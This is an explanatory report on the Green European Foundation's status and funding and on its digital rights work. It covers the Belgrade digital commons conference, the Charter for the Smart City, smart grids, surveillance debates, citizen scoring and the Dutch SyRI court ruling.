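# The Green European Foundation's work on digital rights and democratic technology

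## What is the Green European Foundation, and how did it come to work on digital technology?

The Green European Foundation (GEF) is a political foundation affiliated with the European Green Party, the alliance of Europe's green parties. It organises seminars and training, publishes reports and a magazine, and gets more than nine-tenths of its income from the European Parliament. Most of its programme covers climate, energy, economic policy and, lately, defence. It has done less on digital technology, where its main product is the Charter for the Smart City (2019), a set of principles for local politicians who must decide about sensors, data and algorithms in their towns. The work behind the charter grew out of an older green argument about shared resources, or commons.

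### Status and money

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2025/2445* (2025), which replaced a 2014 regulation, defines a "European political foundation" as a registered organisation that is formally affiliated with a European political party and whose work "underpins and complements" that party's objectives. The permitted work includes studies, conferences and training on European policy, and providing a framework for national foundations and academics to work together. At the end of 2025, the EU budget funded twelve such foundations. GEF dates from 2008 and, according to a European Parliament grant list (2015), was called the Green European Institute until 2010. It was registered in August 2017, according to the *Green European Foundation* entry in the public register of the Authority for European Political Parties and European Political Foundations.

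GEF describes itself as affiliated to the European Green Party but independent from it. EU law limits that independence. A foundation can apply for EU money only through its party. Parliament divides a tenth of the money equally among the foundations and the rest in proportion to their parties' elected MEPs, so GEF's share falls if the Greens do badly in a European election. If the Authority removes a party from the register, it must remove the party's foundation too.

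EU funding may cover at most 95% of a foundation's eligible costs, and GEF runs close to that ceiling. Its revenue in 2024 was €2.72 million, according to the accounts in *Annual Report 2024* (Hubbard, Msika and colleagues, 2025). Parliament supplied €2.55 million of this, including about €216,000 carried over from the year before. Member foundations paid in €142,000 and donors less than €19,000. Grant Thornton approved these figures without reservation in its *Independent auditor's report on the financial year ended 31 December 2024* (2025). Revenue was €2.13 million in 2020, and Grant Thornton's *Independent auditor's report on the financial year ended 31 December 2020* (2021) noted that it was reasonable to assume GEF would continue only as long as Parliament or another funder kept supporting it. Revenue for 2022 was €2.91 million, according to the accounts attached to GEF's *Annual Report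 2023* (2023).

In its June 2026 resolution *European political parties and foundations*, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose raising the funding ceiling to 100%, arguing that funding no longer matched the foundations' tasks.

The Greens/EFA group, in which Green MEPs sit with regionalists from the European Free Alliance, is also a separate body. It works inside Parliament, while GEF does political education outside it, but some people are involved in both. Four Greens/EFA members joined GEF's General Assembly as the group's representatives in November 2024. The European Green Party also has representatives there, and most of the other seats belong to national and regional foundations. These range from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, the German Greens' foundation, which has offices in several countries, to small think tanks in Lithuania or North Macedonia. Hubbard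 and colleagues credit 23 organisations with helping on the projects and events of 2024.

### How a transnational project works

GEF's members decided at the start to spread most of the work across countries instead of concentrating it in Brussels. The present format, in which partners in several countries develop a project's content together, came later. GEF's *Annual Report 2014* presents two projects of that year, on the privatisation of public services and on greener industry, as successful experiments with this format. The industry project involved seven partners and produced six public events, from Dublin to Athens. GEF's staff called it a model to follow and went on to use it.

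A recent project on whether Europe could give up economic growth and still defend itself shows the sequence. According to GEF's *Materials, (De)Growth and Geopolitics (Utrecht)* and related project notes, Wetenschappelijk Bureau GroenLinks, the think tank linked to the Dutch green party GroenLinks, led the work with support from six foundations from Bulgaria, Serbia, Belgium, France, Britain and Spain. The Dutch team held an invitation-only expert meeting in January 2023 and a public debate in Utrecht that May. GEF launched the resulting report in January 2024 and published it in seven more languages, and partners held discussions in Sofia and Lisbon late that year.

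The law partly explains this laborious method. A European foundation may not finance other foundations, directly or indirectly, so GEF cannot give a grant to a partner in Utrecht or Warsaw. It can run joint activities, provided that its own part in them is visible and its payment matches its involvement. The method also gives the lead partner much influence over what a "European" publication contains. Much of GEF's technology work is Dutch work that partners elsewhere discussed, amended and translated. The same Dutch think tank led the smart city and metals projects. One of its staff, Richard Wouters, led the metals project, spoke on post-growth geopolitics, and is listed in the programme of the Oxford roundtable on smart cities described on GEF's *Urban Commons* pages.

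A claim in a GEF report belongs first to the people who wrote it, and is not necessarily GEF's position. GEF's publications routinely carry a notice that the European Parliament is not responsible for their content, since Parliament funds foundations across the political spectrum and can hardly answer for all of them. The reports also tend to state that the views are the authors' own. GEF helps to pay for these reports and chooses to distribute them, but they may not have been put to a vote. Hubbard and colleagues' account of the two General Assemblies of 2024 covers statutes, new members, the work programme and the budget, and mentions no vote on a policy text. A resolution of the European Green Party, by contrast, commits the party. Still, a foundation that returns to the same argument for years presumably agrees with it.

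GEF has published the *Green European Journal* since 2012 and calls it editorially independent. In 2024 it distributed more than 3,000 printed copies and its website had over 200,000 visits. The independence covers the choice and editing of articles but not money, since GEF lists the editor-in-chief among its own staff. GEF describes the magazine as one of political ecology. An article there on artificial intelligence is good evidence of what greens were discussing at the time, but not of what GEF wanted as an institution.

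### The digital projects

Most lists of this work would start in 2016, but there is one earlier event.

- 19 February 2014: conference on data protection in Prague, with the German Green MEP Jan Philipp Albrecht.
- 19–21 May 2016: youth conference "Digital Commons" in Belgrade.
- 24–30 April 2017: seminar on surveillance near Sarajevo, with GEF as one of several supporters.
- 26 May 2017: "(W)E-Democracy" in Brussels, a conference and a paper on online participation.
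- 12 October 2017: workshop on cooperative digital platforms in Brussels.
- 4 November 2017: "Digital Commons in Warsaw", on digital tools for local democracy.
- 2019: the Charter for the Smart City, followed by a sequel project with webinars and a podcast.
- 2021: a project on the metals that digital technology and the energy transition need.

It is hard to tell how much each of these cost, because GEF's audited accounts list spending by type, such as €528,000 for seminars and exhibitions in 2024, and not by project. By that year, digital technology was no longer one of GEF's stated priorities, which were the social side of the green transition and peace and security. Wellbeing and post-growth were themes in both.

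### Belgrade, May 2016

GEF's digital work got its vocabulary from the Belgrade conference. According to GEF's *Youth Conference "Digital Commons" in Belgrade*, the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung and GEF organised it in cooperation with the SHARE Foundation, a Belgrade digital rights group, and the Institute for Political Ecology in Zagreb. SHARE Foundation's *Internet Commons* (2018) lists all four as co-organisers. In *IA representative at the conference on access to information* (2016), Institut Alternativa, a Montenegrin think tank that sent a researcher, credited SHARE with organising the event and the other three with supporting it. GEF was one of several sponsors, and probably not the one that handled the practical work in Belgrade.

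More than a hundred people came. Copyright dominated the first day, with talks on the new EU copyright law and on whether social networks could be a commons. The second day covered open access to research and open innovation. On the third, participants discussed trust in internet governance, public-private partnerships over data, and commons that users govern themselves. Participants included Julia Reda, the Pirate Party MEP who sat with the Greens/EFA group; Peter Sunde of the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay; a Pirate member of Iceland's parliament; data protection officials from Serbia and Slovenia; academics; and investigative journalists. Institut Alternativa's account of the debates includes several topics that GEF later worked on: the transparency of algorithms, the liability of companies that abuse citizens' data, and the influence of big business on the drafting of EU law.

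The organisers set out their reasoning in a concept paper, *European Youth Conference on Internet as a Commons and the New Politics* (2016). They used the American legal scholar Yochai Benkler's definition of a commons, in which no single person has exclusive control over the use of a resource, and the rules for using it can range from none to formal rules that are enforced. They described the internet as a public space threatened both by telecom and internet companies, which were centralising and commercialising it, and by states, which were regulating, watching and censoring it. Because people met and talked on platforms such as Facebook and Google, which earned money from their every action, the organisers saw an "effective enclosure and manipulation of our public spaces".

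Much of this wording came from an October 2015 conference in the European Parliament, held by the Greens/EFA group, the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung and the Commons Network, an advocacy group. Reda spoke there and Benkler appeared by video, according to Commons Network's *Internet as a Commons in the European Parliament*. The announcement in Greens/EFA's *Internet as a Commons* (2015) has nearly the same passage about the two threats, but mentions state regulation and censorship rather than surveillance. The copy on the Center for Digital Democracy's website ends with a call to "re-decentralize and reclaim the Internet for all". GEF's stated aim for Belgrade was to re-decentralise and reclaim the internet as a commons "which also leaves it ...".

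That added clause is less of a contradiction than it looks, because Benkler's definition of a commons rules out exclusive control but not trade. Shops do business on a public street without owning it or deciding who may walk down it. Re-decentralising the internet in this sense would mean spreading control of servers, platforms and connections among many parties, while leaving companies free to sell things over it to one another and to the public. But the organisers also objected to commercialisation as such, to "the market encroaching on all aspects of our daily lives", and an internet full of small advertisers tracking their visitors would be decentralised and still open to that objection. The organisers also called for democratic control of infrastructure and asked how to achieve it while still building first-rate networks, but they did not answer the question.

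Their more modest practical aims were to get young people to join European networks and local commons projects, and to prepare Serbian activists for the intellectual property chapter of Serbia's EU membership talks. They also planned a public declaration, but the three later accounts of the event, by GEF, SHARE and Institut Alternativa, do not mention one.

### From land and energy to data

Digital commons are data, software, knowledge or networks that a community shares and governs, instead of a company owning them. Greens moved easily from shared land to shared software because the theory of the commons was already expanding in that direction. In 2009 the political scientist Elinor Ostrom won the Nobel prize in economics for showing that communities can manage natural resources sustainably without direct control by the state or the market. According to the event notes collected with GEF's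 *Digital Commons in Warsaw* (2017), others then extended the idea to things that people make, cities and immaterial resources.

GEF had begun a transnational project called Reclaim the Commons in 2015, and on its *Reclaim the Commons* page it calls the commons "a fundamental part of the Green political ideology". The debate about the commons also covered energy. Bloemen and Hammerstein reported in the *Green European Journal* that the European Parliament voted on an amendment to recognise energy as a common good in the same month as the Belgrade conference.

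The idea appealed because it let Greens who disliked both privatised utilities and remote state ones raise the same objections about platforms and data. They could also describe longer copyright terms and wider patents as enclosure, the old word for fencing off common land. Greens also had an interest as a party. The project page presents them as a possible "vanguard" in using technology to renew democracy, and includes the question of how a political party can reinvent itself.

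Too many sheep will ruin a meadow, and Ostrom's communities succeeded by limiting use. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so the danger for software, research papers and maps is that somebody locks others out, and the commons argument for sharing more works well. It works less well for personal data, because a patient whose medical file circulates freely has lost privacy, however democratically the community governs the file. Participants in Belgrade discussed this conflict between privacy and access to information, so the difficulty was known from the beginning. The idea of the commons gave greens a strong argument against monopoly and a weaker one against surveillance, for which they also needed the language of individual rights.

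In 2017 GEF gave Reclaim the Commons an explicitly digital theme. The Flemish think tank Oikos coordinated the project, with support from partners in Wallonia, France, Poland and Eastern Europe. The emphasis moved from the internet as a whole to tools that a town or an association could run. Two people from CoopCycle, a cooperative platform from Paris, spoke at an October workshop in Brussels on alternatives to companies like Uber and Airbnb. Decidim, Barcelona's online participation platform, featured at both the Brussels conference in May and the Warsaw workshop in November. City councils can choose their own software and write conditions into their contracts, and GEF's partners turned to cities next.

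## What does the Charter for the Smart City say, and who made it?

On 4 November 2019 GEF published the *Charter for the Smart City* (2019), a 46-page booklet for green politicians and activists. A smart city uses sensors, large data sets and algorithms to run its services and public space. GEF (2019) wrote in the project plan that many local politicians found it hard to keep up with the technologies in their own cities, let alone make informed choices about them. GEF and its partners set out to write 10 to 20 principles that a councillor could use when, for example, a company offers to put cameras in the street lamps.

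The charter rests on the idea that people make technology, which then influences how they live and even what they consider right. If a town installs cameras at every crossing, for example, its residents may gradually come to expect less privacy and so judge the cameras less strictly. GEF concludes that engineers and managers should not make such decisions alone, and that new technology needs public debate and democratic control. A simpler argument for the same conclusion is that councils spend public money and manage public space. But if technology does shift people's standards, that is an extra reason to hold the debate before the cameras go up, when residents have not yet got used to them.

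GEF wants smart cities to be based on six values: democracy, connectedness, human dignity, privacy, sustainability and equality. It also asks who owns the data that a city collects and which decisions people can responsibly leave to algorithms. The charter covers discrimination by algorithms, automated facial recognition and smart mobility, and warns that using big data against benefit fraud may lead to "class injustice". GEF offers the principles as "starting points for democratic debate and informed moral judgment", so two councils could accept all six values and still disagree about facial recognition.

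### Residents who measure, report and experiment

Wetenschappelijk Bureau GroenLinks, under the name Bureau de Helling, put principles from the Charter online as separate texts. GEF planned to add conclusions from its 2020 webinars to the online version, so its wording may differ from the booklet's. One group of principles, headed "Democratising the development of technology", includes the idea that a city should be smart "thanks to citizens" as well as for them.

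Bureau de Helling's *Democratising the development of technology* says that this begins at school. Children should learn how technology influences their lives, though they need not all become experts in it. Schools should also foster the talents in which artificial intelligence does not excel, which it lists as imagination, initiative, empathy and moral judgement. The list predates today's AI systems, and it is no longer safe to assume that AI does not excel in imagination and initiative. Moral judgement seems worth teaching regardless of what machines can do.

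The Charter for the Smart City says that adults should be able to use technology on problems they care about, with the city's help. Its main example is Curious Noses, an air pollution study in Antwerp. In 2016 two thousand residents fixed sensors to their windows for a month to measure the nitrogen dioxide in their streets, with support from the municipality and scientists. At about 45% of the measuring points, the concentration was above the limit set by the EU and the World Health Organisation, mainly because of cars. Air pollution moved up the political agenda, and the regional authorities adjusted how they measured it. In 2018 twenty thousand people took part when the study was repeated across Flanders.

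This is a good example for a green charter because residents monitor the air themselves, without anyone tracking when a particular resident leaves the house. It also shows how much such projects depend on experts. The main EU limit for nitrogen dioxide is a yearly average, so a month of readings is weak evidence until experts correct for the season and the weather. Participation is voluntary, so a street where nobody signs up is missing from the map, however dirty its air is.

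In 2020 GEF and its Czech partner, the Institute for Active Citizenship, organised a webinar on citizen science for Czech and Slovak cities. The programme included a talk by Alena Bartoňová of the Norwegian Institute for Air Research on how easier access to monitoring equipment makes people more interested in the air they breathe. Thomas van Oppens, a city councillor from Leuven in Belgium, was to explain how residents there count traffic independently and what the city does with the numbers. Dana Mareková, a lawyer and activist from Bratislava, was to describe air measurements before an international clean air forum in 2019 and how city and state officials reacted to them. The officials' reaction is probably the most useful subject for campaigners, because measurements achieve little if officials can ignore them.

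The final speaker, Michal Šindelář of the Partnership Foundation in Brno, was to talk about using cyclists' data to improve conditions for cycling. This case is harder than Antwerp's because the cyclists collect data about themselves, and a record of someone's rides usually starts and ends at their front door. A city that wants to know where cyclists brake or queue would need to cut off the ends of each trip, or combine many trips, before anyone else sees the data.

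Bureau de Helling also wants cities to give residents an app for reporting full rubbish containers and broken street lamps. The app should tell people what the city did about their report, even if it did nothing, because this makes it easier to hold the government to account. The city should also give a substantive answer to residents' suggestions, including those it rejects.

Cities should also leave room for experiments and change municipal rules that block promising ones. In Brussels, groups of households compost their organic waste with worms in nearly 200 places, and the regional government has helped fund a citizens' initiative that supports them. Some designers want to add sensors and software to these "worm hotels". The example supports the argument for funding and flexible rules better than the argument about data, because the sensors are optional. Bureau de Helling adds that a failed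 experiment is "not a political sin". That is sensible advice for composting, but experiments that affect people's benefits or liberty need more care.

### Open software and shared knowledge

In another principle under the same heading, Bureau de Helling wants cities to expect their business partners not to restrict access to technology and data through patents, trade secrets and data licences. Companies should contribute what they learn to a public commons, unless there is a clear risk of abuse. Bureau de Helling argues that a community that shares the risks of an innovation should also share the returns.

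Governments should run their own computers on open standards and free, open-source software, which anyone may inspect, change and pass on. Programs from different suppliers can then exchange data, records stay readable in the long term, and a city can change supplier without replacing everything it has. According to Bureau de Helling, Barcelona spent 80% of its computing budget on open-source projects because it wanted control over its own systems. It publishes the software it develops, including its participation platform Decidim, which dozens of other cities, from Helsinki to Mexico City, have adopted.

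A town of 20,000 people lacks Barcelona's size and in-house developers. It can copy Decidim for free but still has to pay somebody to install it, keep it secure and provide support when it breaks. It also has less power to insist on terms that a supplier dislikes, and a company that must give away what it learns may charge more. Towns therefore have reason to buy together or share staff, and the reuse of Decidim shows that one city's spending can save others a good deal of work.

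Governments often use technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), or require companies to follow them, but many of these standards are behind a paywall. Bureau de Helling objects that residents must then buy a copy to check a rule their government relies on. It proposes that governments either stop referring to paywalled standards or try to make them free.

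Under the Charter, algorithms that a government uses to make decisions must be open to checking, and the government must be able to justify each decision. A supplier's intellectual property may not prevent this. These requirements go further than publishing source code, which would not be enough. The code of a system that has learned its rules from data may contain little more than the learning method, and it will not show a resident why the city refused her a permit. Because the city must give reasons, it has to buy a system it can explain or leave the decision to an official.

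### The drafting

GEF calls the charter collaborative and says more than 100 experts, politicians and activists shared ideas at meetings or online. It also names Richard Wouters of Wetenschappelijk Bureau GroenLinks, who led the project, as author. The other initial partners were the Green Economics Institute in Britain and the Institute for Active Citizenship. They worked from the values in the European Green Party's charter and a charter for Dutch cities that Wouters's think tank was writing in 2018.

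Participants had a draft in front of them from the first meeting, which took place in Brussels in March 2019. GEF's announcements describe five roundtables:

| Place | Chair | Who could attend |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels | Dirk Holemans, GEF board member and coordinator of Oikos | Invited politicians, NGOs, trade unions and people from the technology sector |
| Brno | Michal Berg, GEF board member | Invited politicians, academics and technology experts, mainly from Central and Eastern Europe |
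| Oxford | None named; Wouters gave the introduction | Anyone who registered, up to about 30 people |
| Utrecht | Judith Sargentini, former Dutch MEP | Invited participants |
| Oslo | None named | Invited participants, during a European Green Party conference for local councillors |

Participants in Brussels, Brno and Utrecht first commented on the whole draft, then spent a second session on its most controversial points. The programme in GEF's *Roundtable on Smart Cities (Oxford)* (2019) was broader, and participants discussed which values were at stake and whether new rules were necessary before they turned to the text. They heard from Martin Fodor, a Green councillor in Bristol who was preparing a report on smart cities for the Council of Europe's congress of local authorities. Later they looked for gaps in the principles and discussed the draft's "green character". Anyone could comment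 on the draft on the project's website until mid-August 2019.

Four of the five meetings were closed, which is awkward for a charter whose first demand is public debate. There are decent reasons for closing them. Politicians and company staff talk more frankly about controversial points among invited guests, and thirty people in a room can work through a draft, which a public meeting usually cannot. The online draft was also open to everybody. And the charter binds nobody, so publishing it doesn't impose anything on residents the way a city does when it installs sensors without asking them.

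Still, people who comment on an online draft about algorithms tend to know about algorithms already. The invitations went to politicians, experts and organised groups, but the charter's concern for equality is partly for residents who belong to none of these. GEF reports how many people contributed but not what they changed. Under the charter's online text, a city that receives suggestions from its residents should do more than this. The process was good enough for advice from greens to greens. A council that wants to adopt the principles as policy should hold its own public debate about them, as GEF implies by calling them starting points.

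GEF was more involved in this text than in many of its reports. Two of its board members chaired roundtables, although the starting draft and the main author were Dutch.

### A conflict of values: smart electricity grids

The six values can conflict. GEF devoted a 2020 webinar, with Wetenschappelijk Bureau GroenLinks and Oikos, to one such case, the smart electricity grid. A grid must match supply and demand at every moment. Coal and gas plants can follow demand, but wind and solar power depend on the weather, so a fully renewable system needs storage, or demand that moves with the supply. A smart grid helps by using software that combines data on the weather forecast, the available storage, and the willingness of households and companies to use electricity at another time for a better price.

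For example, a parked car charges on a windy night, when the electricity price falls, and a heat pump pauses for half an hour on a still winter evening, when the price rises. The household can earn money from this only if its supplier knows roughly when it used electricity. But frequent meter readings also reveal when people get up, when they go on holiday and how many nights a week the house is empty. The detailed data needed for sustainability therefore conflicts with the privacy goal of collecting as little as possible. Changing prices also affect equality, because a homeowner with an electric car and a battery can profit from them, while a tenant with an old fridge and an electric heater mostly just pays them.

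Engineers can reduce the conflict between sustainability and privacy. The grid can send prices to every home, where a device uses them to schedule car charging, so the detailed data never leaves the house. The operator then needs only the total for a neighbourhood and enough data from each home to calculate its bill. The European Greens took this general approach in *On smart cities* (2021), the party resolution inspired by the charter, calling privacy by design "paramount" for smart grids.

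Combining households' electricity use into a total protects privacy less well in small groups. If each home uses half a kilowatt on average and somebody switches on a two-kilowatt kettle, the total for a thousand homes rises by 0.4%, which nobody could pick out. The total for thirty homes rises by about 13%. Greens tend to like small grids because the users can own and govern them together. GEF invited comment from Yvonne van Sark, who presided over the homeowners' association of Schoon Schip, an Amsterdam community with its own smart microgrid. But a household's habits are easiest to see on a small grid, and the people looking at the data may live next door. Democracy and privacy conflict here even though no large company is involved.

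The other speakers were Fabian Reetz of a German renewable energy foundation, who spoke about how the grids work, and Christine Milchram of Delft University of Technology, who spoke about fairness and privacy in their design. The charter's values help a council notice that such a grid has privacy and fairness problems, but not decide how much privacy to give up for each tonne of carbon saved. A council could reasonably make participation voluntary, keep a fixed price for people who cannot shift their use, and accept a somewhat less efficient grid in return.

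### The sequel in 2020

GEF spent a second year spreading the text, under the name "A Charter for the Smart City II". It offered the charter in Dutch, French, German and Czech as well as English. The pandemic moved most of the planned meetings online, including webinars on citizen scoring and on surveillance during the crisis. Many of these events were open to anyone who registered, so most of the public discussion came after publication. GEF said it might add conclusions from several of the events to the online version of the charter.

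The Dutch-German event was planned as a workshop in Glanerbrug, a Dutch village on the border, but became a two-hour online meeting on 5 June, according to GEF's *Public Values in Smart Cities (Webinar for the Euregio)* (2020). Tom van den Nieuwenhuijzen, a member of the Dutch parliament, chaired it. Officials from Enschede and Münster were to give ten-minute presentations on their cities' projects, and participants would then discuss conflicting values with examples from their own towns. They could speak Dutch, German or English, without interpreters.

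In Liège, people could meet in person again on 28 August. Etopia, a Belgian green foundation, supported a debate in French between Wouters, two politicians from the green party Ecolo, and staff of the Smart City Institute and the regional digital agency. They were to discuss how the charter fitted Wallonia's plan for a "smart region" and whether local applications brought any real benefit. It helps to ask the second question early, because a council that finds no benefit in a technology does not need to debate its risks.

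The organisers used both open-source and commercial software for their own events. CDN, the network of young greens in Eastern Europe, held two webinars on Jitsi, an open-source platform that people could use without an account. Most of the other webinars ran on Zoom or Webex, and some events were streamed on Facebook. A foundation is not a city government and needs people to be able to find its webinars, but these choices are a small example of how hard it is to leave the big platforms, even for people campaigning for alternatives.

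### What CDN added from Eastern Europe

CDN had planned to train 25 young people in Riga from 26 to 30 May 2020. They would learn to critically assess technology in cities and examine the charter from a Central and Eastern European point of view. The training probably did not take place there. The preparatory team was due to meet in Riga on 14 and 15 March, when much of Europe was closing schools and borders, and GEF's overview of the sequel lists webinars, a podcast and a book but no training.

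CDN's online events covered some of the same topics in a different style. One was about how television series such as *Black Mirror*, newspapers and companies like IBM tell stories about smart cities, and who decides how people talk about them. Another, with the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak, was about whether technology could help cities stop depending on economic growth. A workshop on inclusion was meant to contribute to a manifesto for Eastern European cities. The podcast follows residents of one city as digital technology changes their daily lives.

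The call for the Riga team was open to young people from 27 countries and territories, including Ukraine, Turkey, Azerbaijan and Belarus. Many of these are outside the EU, so EU data protection law does not cover their city governments. The charter is a guide for local politicians who can debate and vote. An activist in Minsk in 2020 had no freely elected council to persuade and would have had more use for advice on organising and objecting.

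The title of CDN's book, *Organise! Object! Outsmart the Paradigm!*, suggests that its editors thought so too. The book came out on 14 December 2020 and has 172 pages, nearly four times as many as the charter. GEF (2020) presents it as a way to learn about smart cities with "an added Eastern European perspective", have some fun and feel able to promote critical solutions at home. Besides English, it is available in Albanian, Croatian, Russian and Turkish, none of which GEF had offered for the charter.

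## What is the case against surveillance and citizen scoring, and does it hold?

In April 2017 about 40 young people met near Sarajevo for "Digitised Security", a seminar that CDN organised with support from GEF and others. GEF's *Digitised Security* traces the idea to a webinar about political reactions to terrorist attacks in Paris. The organisers thought censorship and mass surveillance were becoming the norm, and they wanted to change how people argued about both. Three years later GEF turned to citizen scoring, in which public bodies use personal data and algorithms to rate people by predicted risk.

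### Security against privacy

CDN's *Does national security justify mass surveillance?* (2017) describes a discussion in Sarajevo about whether people should give up some freedom for a feeling of security. The participants rejected this choice as a "false dichotomy". They concluded that privacy and security can coexist online, and that European politicians should look for solutions that protect both.

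Encryption that stops the police from reading a message, for example, also stops a thief from reading it, so a government that weakens encryption makes its own citizens less secure. At what CDN calls the first CryptoParty in Sarajevo, a workshop on privacy tools, participants learned to encrypt email and hard drives. They also learned about the anonymity network Tor and open-source software.

But privacy and security do sometimes conflict. If police cannot open a suspect's phone, they may miss evidence, and somebody has to decide how much that matters. Scanning everybody's messages would probably also catch a few plotters the police would otherwise miss. One of the seminar's aims was to analyse why surveillance policies "are ineffective at increasing security". This assumes that the policies are ineffective, and CDN's report gives no evidence that they are.

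The rarity of terrorists is a strong objection to using mass surveillance to find unknown suspects. Suppose that 100 people in a country of ten million are planning an attack. A program reads everyone's messages, spots 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. The police get about 100,000 names, of which 99 belong to plotters. The objection is weaker against storing data so that police can look up a known suspect later, where the main concerns are the loss of privacy and the risk of abuse.

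The speakers came from the SHARE Foundation, GEF, the Sarajevo NGO One World Platform and the Internet Society, which works on how the internet is run. They covered internet governance, feminist principles for the internet, online campaigning, and how Facebook's algorithms can expose personal information. Participants also looked at seven cases of censorship or surveillance, from France to Kuwait, and had to guess which ones the organisers had made up. The team that prepared the seminar said it took neither side in the security debate, which is hard to reconcile with the subtitle, "How to read the surveillance discourse and fight it!"

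They concluded that there is no such thing as "digital rights", because people have the same rights online and offline. This principle is useful to campaigners, who can then rely on long-established rights. But new rules are still needed. A person usually notices when an official searches her house but not when one searches her records, so she also needs a right to know when her records are searched.

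The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, in 2012. CDN's report of a talk by GEF's Dirk Holemans says the Greens/EFA group "initiated" the law, which is wrong, and got it through Parliament. The German Green MEP Jan Philipp Albrecht did steer it through Parliament as rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position and leads its negotiations. Kornbeck (2018), in *Young Europeans and digital activism*, calls this a "legislative marathon" with 4,000 amendments. The Greens can fairly claim a leading part in shaping the law, but they also needed the votes of larger groups and the agreement of national governments.

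### How a citizen score works

GEF and Wetenschappelijk Bureau GroenLinks held a webinar on citizen scoring in 2020. Its announcement, GEF's *Citizen scoring – towards a surveillance state for the poor?* (2020), gives two examples of what governments try to predict: which benefit recipients are most likely to commit fraud, and which children are most at risk of abuse or neglect. Lina Dencik of Cardiff University was to present research on British authorities, and Ronald Huissen was to present a Dutch court case against the fraud-detection system SyRI. Martin Fodor, a Green councillor from Bristol, and Kathalijne Buitenweg, a GroenLinks member of the Dutch parliament, were to respond.

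The Hague District Court (2020) described in its judgment how SyRI worked:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax administration, asked the minister of social affairs to run a project.
2. They handed over records from up to 17 categories, including work, tax, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and benefits.
3. A separate agency merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
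4. Software gave points for each warning sign, with more points for less probable ones, and marked everybody whose total reached a threshold.
5. The agency restored the names of these people and passed their data to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who chose the cases worth investigating.
6. The minister sent the participating bodies a "risk report" on each of them and could keep it for up to two years.

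One warning sign was a couple on benefits who had registered at different addresses but lived together. Others were a bank balance that had grown very fast in a year, and several lock-up garages together with several newly registered vehicles. In an earlier project, officials had used water consumption in 65 municipalities to check the living situation of people on social assistance. A risk report was not proof of fraud, and officials could not penalise anyone on that basis alone.

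SyRI shows how the "class injustice" the charter warns about can happen. The law also let officials use the system against tax fraud and breaches of labour law, which rich people and companies commit too, but the government confirmed in court that it had only used SyRI in "problem districts".

Suppose 2% of households in a poor district and 2% in a rich one cheat the state. If inspectors check a thousand households in the poor district and none in the rich one, they find about 20 cheats, all in the poor district. The figures then seem to confirm that the poor district is the problem. SyRI could have reinforced this impression, because the government had to evaluate its risk model using the results of investigations, which in this example cover only the poor district.

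### What British authorities were doing

The Data Justice Lab, Dencik's research group at Cardiff, published *Data Scores as Governance* in late 2018 after a year of research. The researchers sent 423 freedom of information requests, mostly to local authorities, and received responses to about a quarter. They also interviewed public sector workers and civil society organisations, according to *The 'golden view'* (2019), an academic article based on the same research. In an announcement of *Data Scores as Governance*, Hintz (2018) described systems that combine data from several sources to categorise people, allocate services and predict behaviour.

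Privacy International's *Data scoring in UK councils lacks consistency or oversight* summarises research that found no systematic information about where these systems were in use, and no common standards across the six cases studied closely. Some councils built their own systems and others bought them from companies such as Experian, Xantura, Callcredit and Capita. Councils differed widely in how much they told the public. The researchers raised concerns about how much data councils collected and shared, and about possible bias.

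The study received too few responses to show how common scoring was in Britain. Interviews and document requests can reveal how a system works and what worries people about it, but not how often its scores are wrong. Measuring that would require the scores and a record of what later happened to each person. Still, if a research team cannot find out after a year which councils score their residents, the residents are unlikely to know either.

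### The governments' case

Governments want to find fraud, protect children and save staff time. In the SyRI case, the Dutch government cited €153 million in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud, and the claimants did not dispute these figures. It also argued that fraud weakens public support for benefits, which people who depend on benefits have good reason to worry about.

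Scoring can save inspectors a lot of time even when it is often wrong. Suppose that 500 out of 10,000 benefit recipients cheat, and a model flags 80% of the cheats and 10% of the honest people. Of the 1,350 people flagged, 400 are cheats, whereas inspectors who picked 1,350 people at random would catch about 68. But the other 950 people flagged, more than two-thirds of the total, are honest. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to them. A request for a missing document is a minor inconvenience, but a frozen payment can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

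The case for scoring is in one way stronger for child protection, because missing an abused child is much worse than missing a false claim. A social worker with 40 families also has to decide whom to visit first, and her own judgement may be biased too. But an unjustified investigation can frighten a family, and parents who expect one may stop asking for help. A score is easier to defend if it leads to an offer of help rather than an investigation.

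Agencies do not always separate fraud investigation from care. The Dutch minister said that neighbourhood projects against fraud also aimed to improve living conditions and to offer care to people who avoided it. A resident who got a visit could not easily tell whether its purpose was to check for fraud or to offer help.

The claimants proposed the simpler step of demanding better proof when people apply for benefits. They also argued that SyRI projects had produced no results. The court did not accept either point as a reason to strike the system down, and held that the government need not prove in advance that such a system works. That may be legally correct, but a city council should want evidence that a system works before buying it.

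### What the court in The Hague decided

The case against SyRI came from several Dutch civil rights and privacy groups, an organisation for psychotherapists, a national council for benefit clients and two individuals. The trade union federation FNV joined them. Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned the court of threats to human rights, "in particular for the poorest in society", according to the American Society of International Law.

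On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, home and correspondence. The judges applied a right set out in 1950 to a new technology, much as the participants in Sarajevo had wanted. They agreed with the government that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state should use new technology to do so. But they found the law did not strike a fair balance between this aim and people's privacy.

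Secrecy was the main problem. The government would not disclose the risk model or its warning signs, because people could then adapt their behaviour. It told the court that SyRI was a "simple decision tree" and not a self-learning system, but the judges could not check this. The government also did not have to tell people that it had processed their data or written a risk report about them. The judges found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against such a report.

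The judges also found it hard to imagine any personal data that SyRI could not use. Each participating body judged for itself whether its own data was necessary, and no independent party reviewed the whole project beforehand. The judges saw a risk that SyRI would make links based on bias, for example against poor people or immigrants, but they did not find that it discriminated. Because of the secrecy, they could not tell whether the safeguards were enough.

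The claimants asked for more than they got:

| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Strip the SyRI rules of binding force | Granted |
| Do the same for the general rules on sharing data between agencies | Refused |
| Make the government disclose the risk models from two projects | Refused; another legal procedure was available |
| Make the government destroy all data collected for SyRI | Refused as too general |
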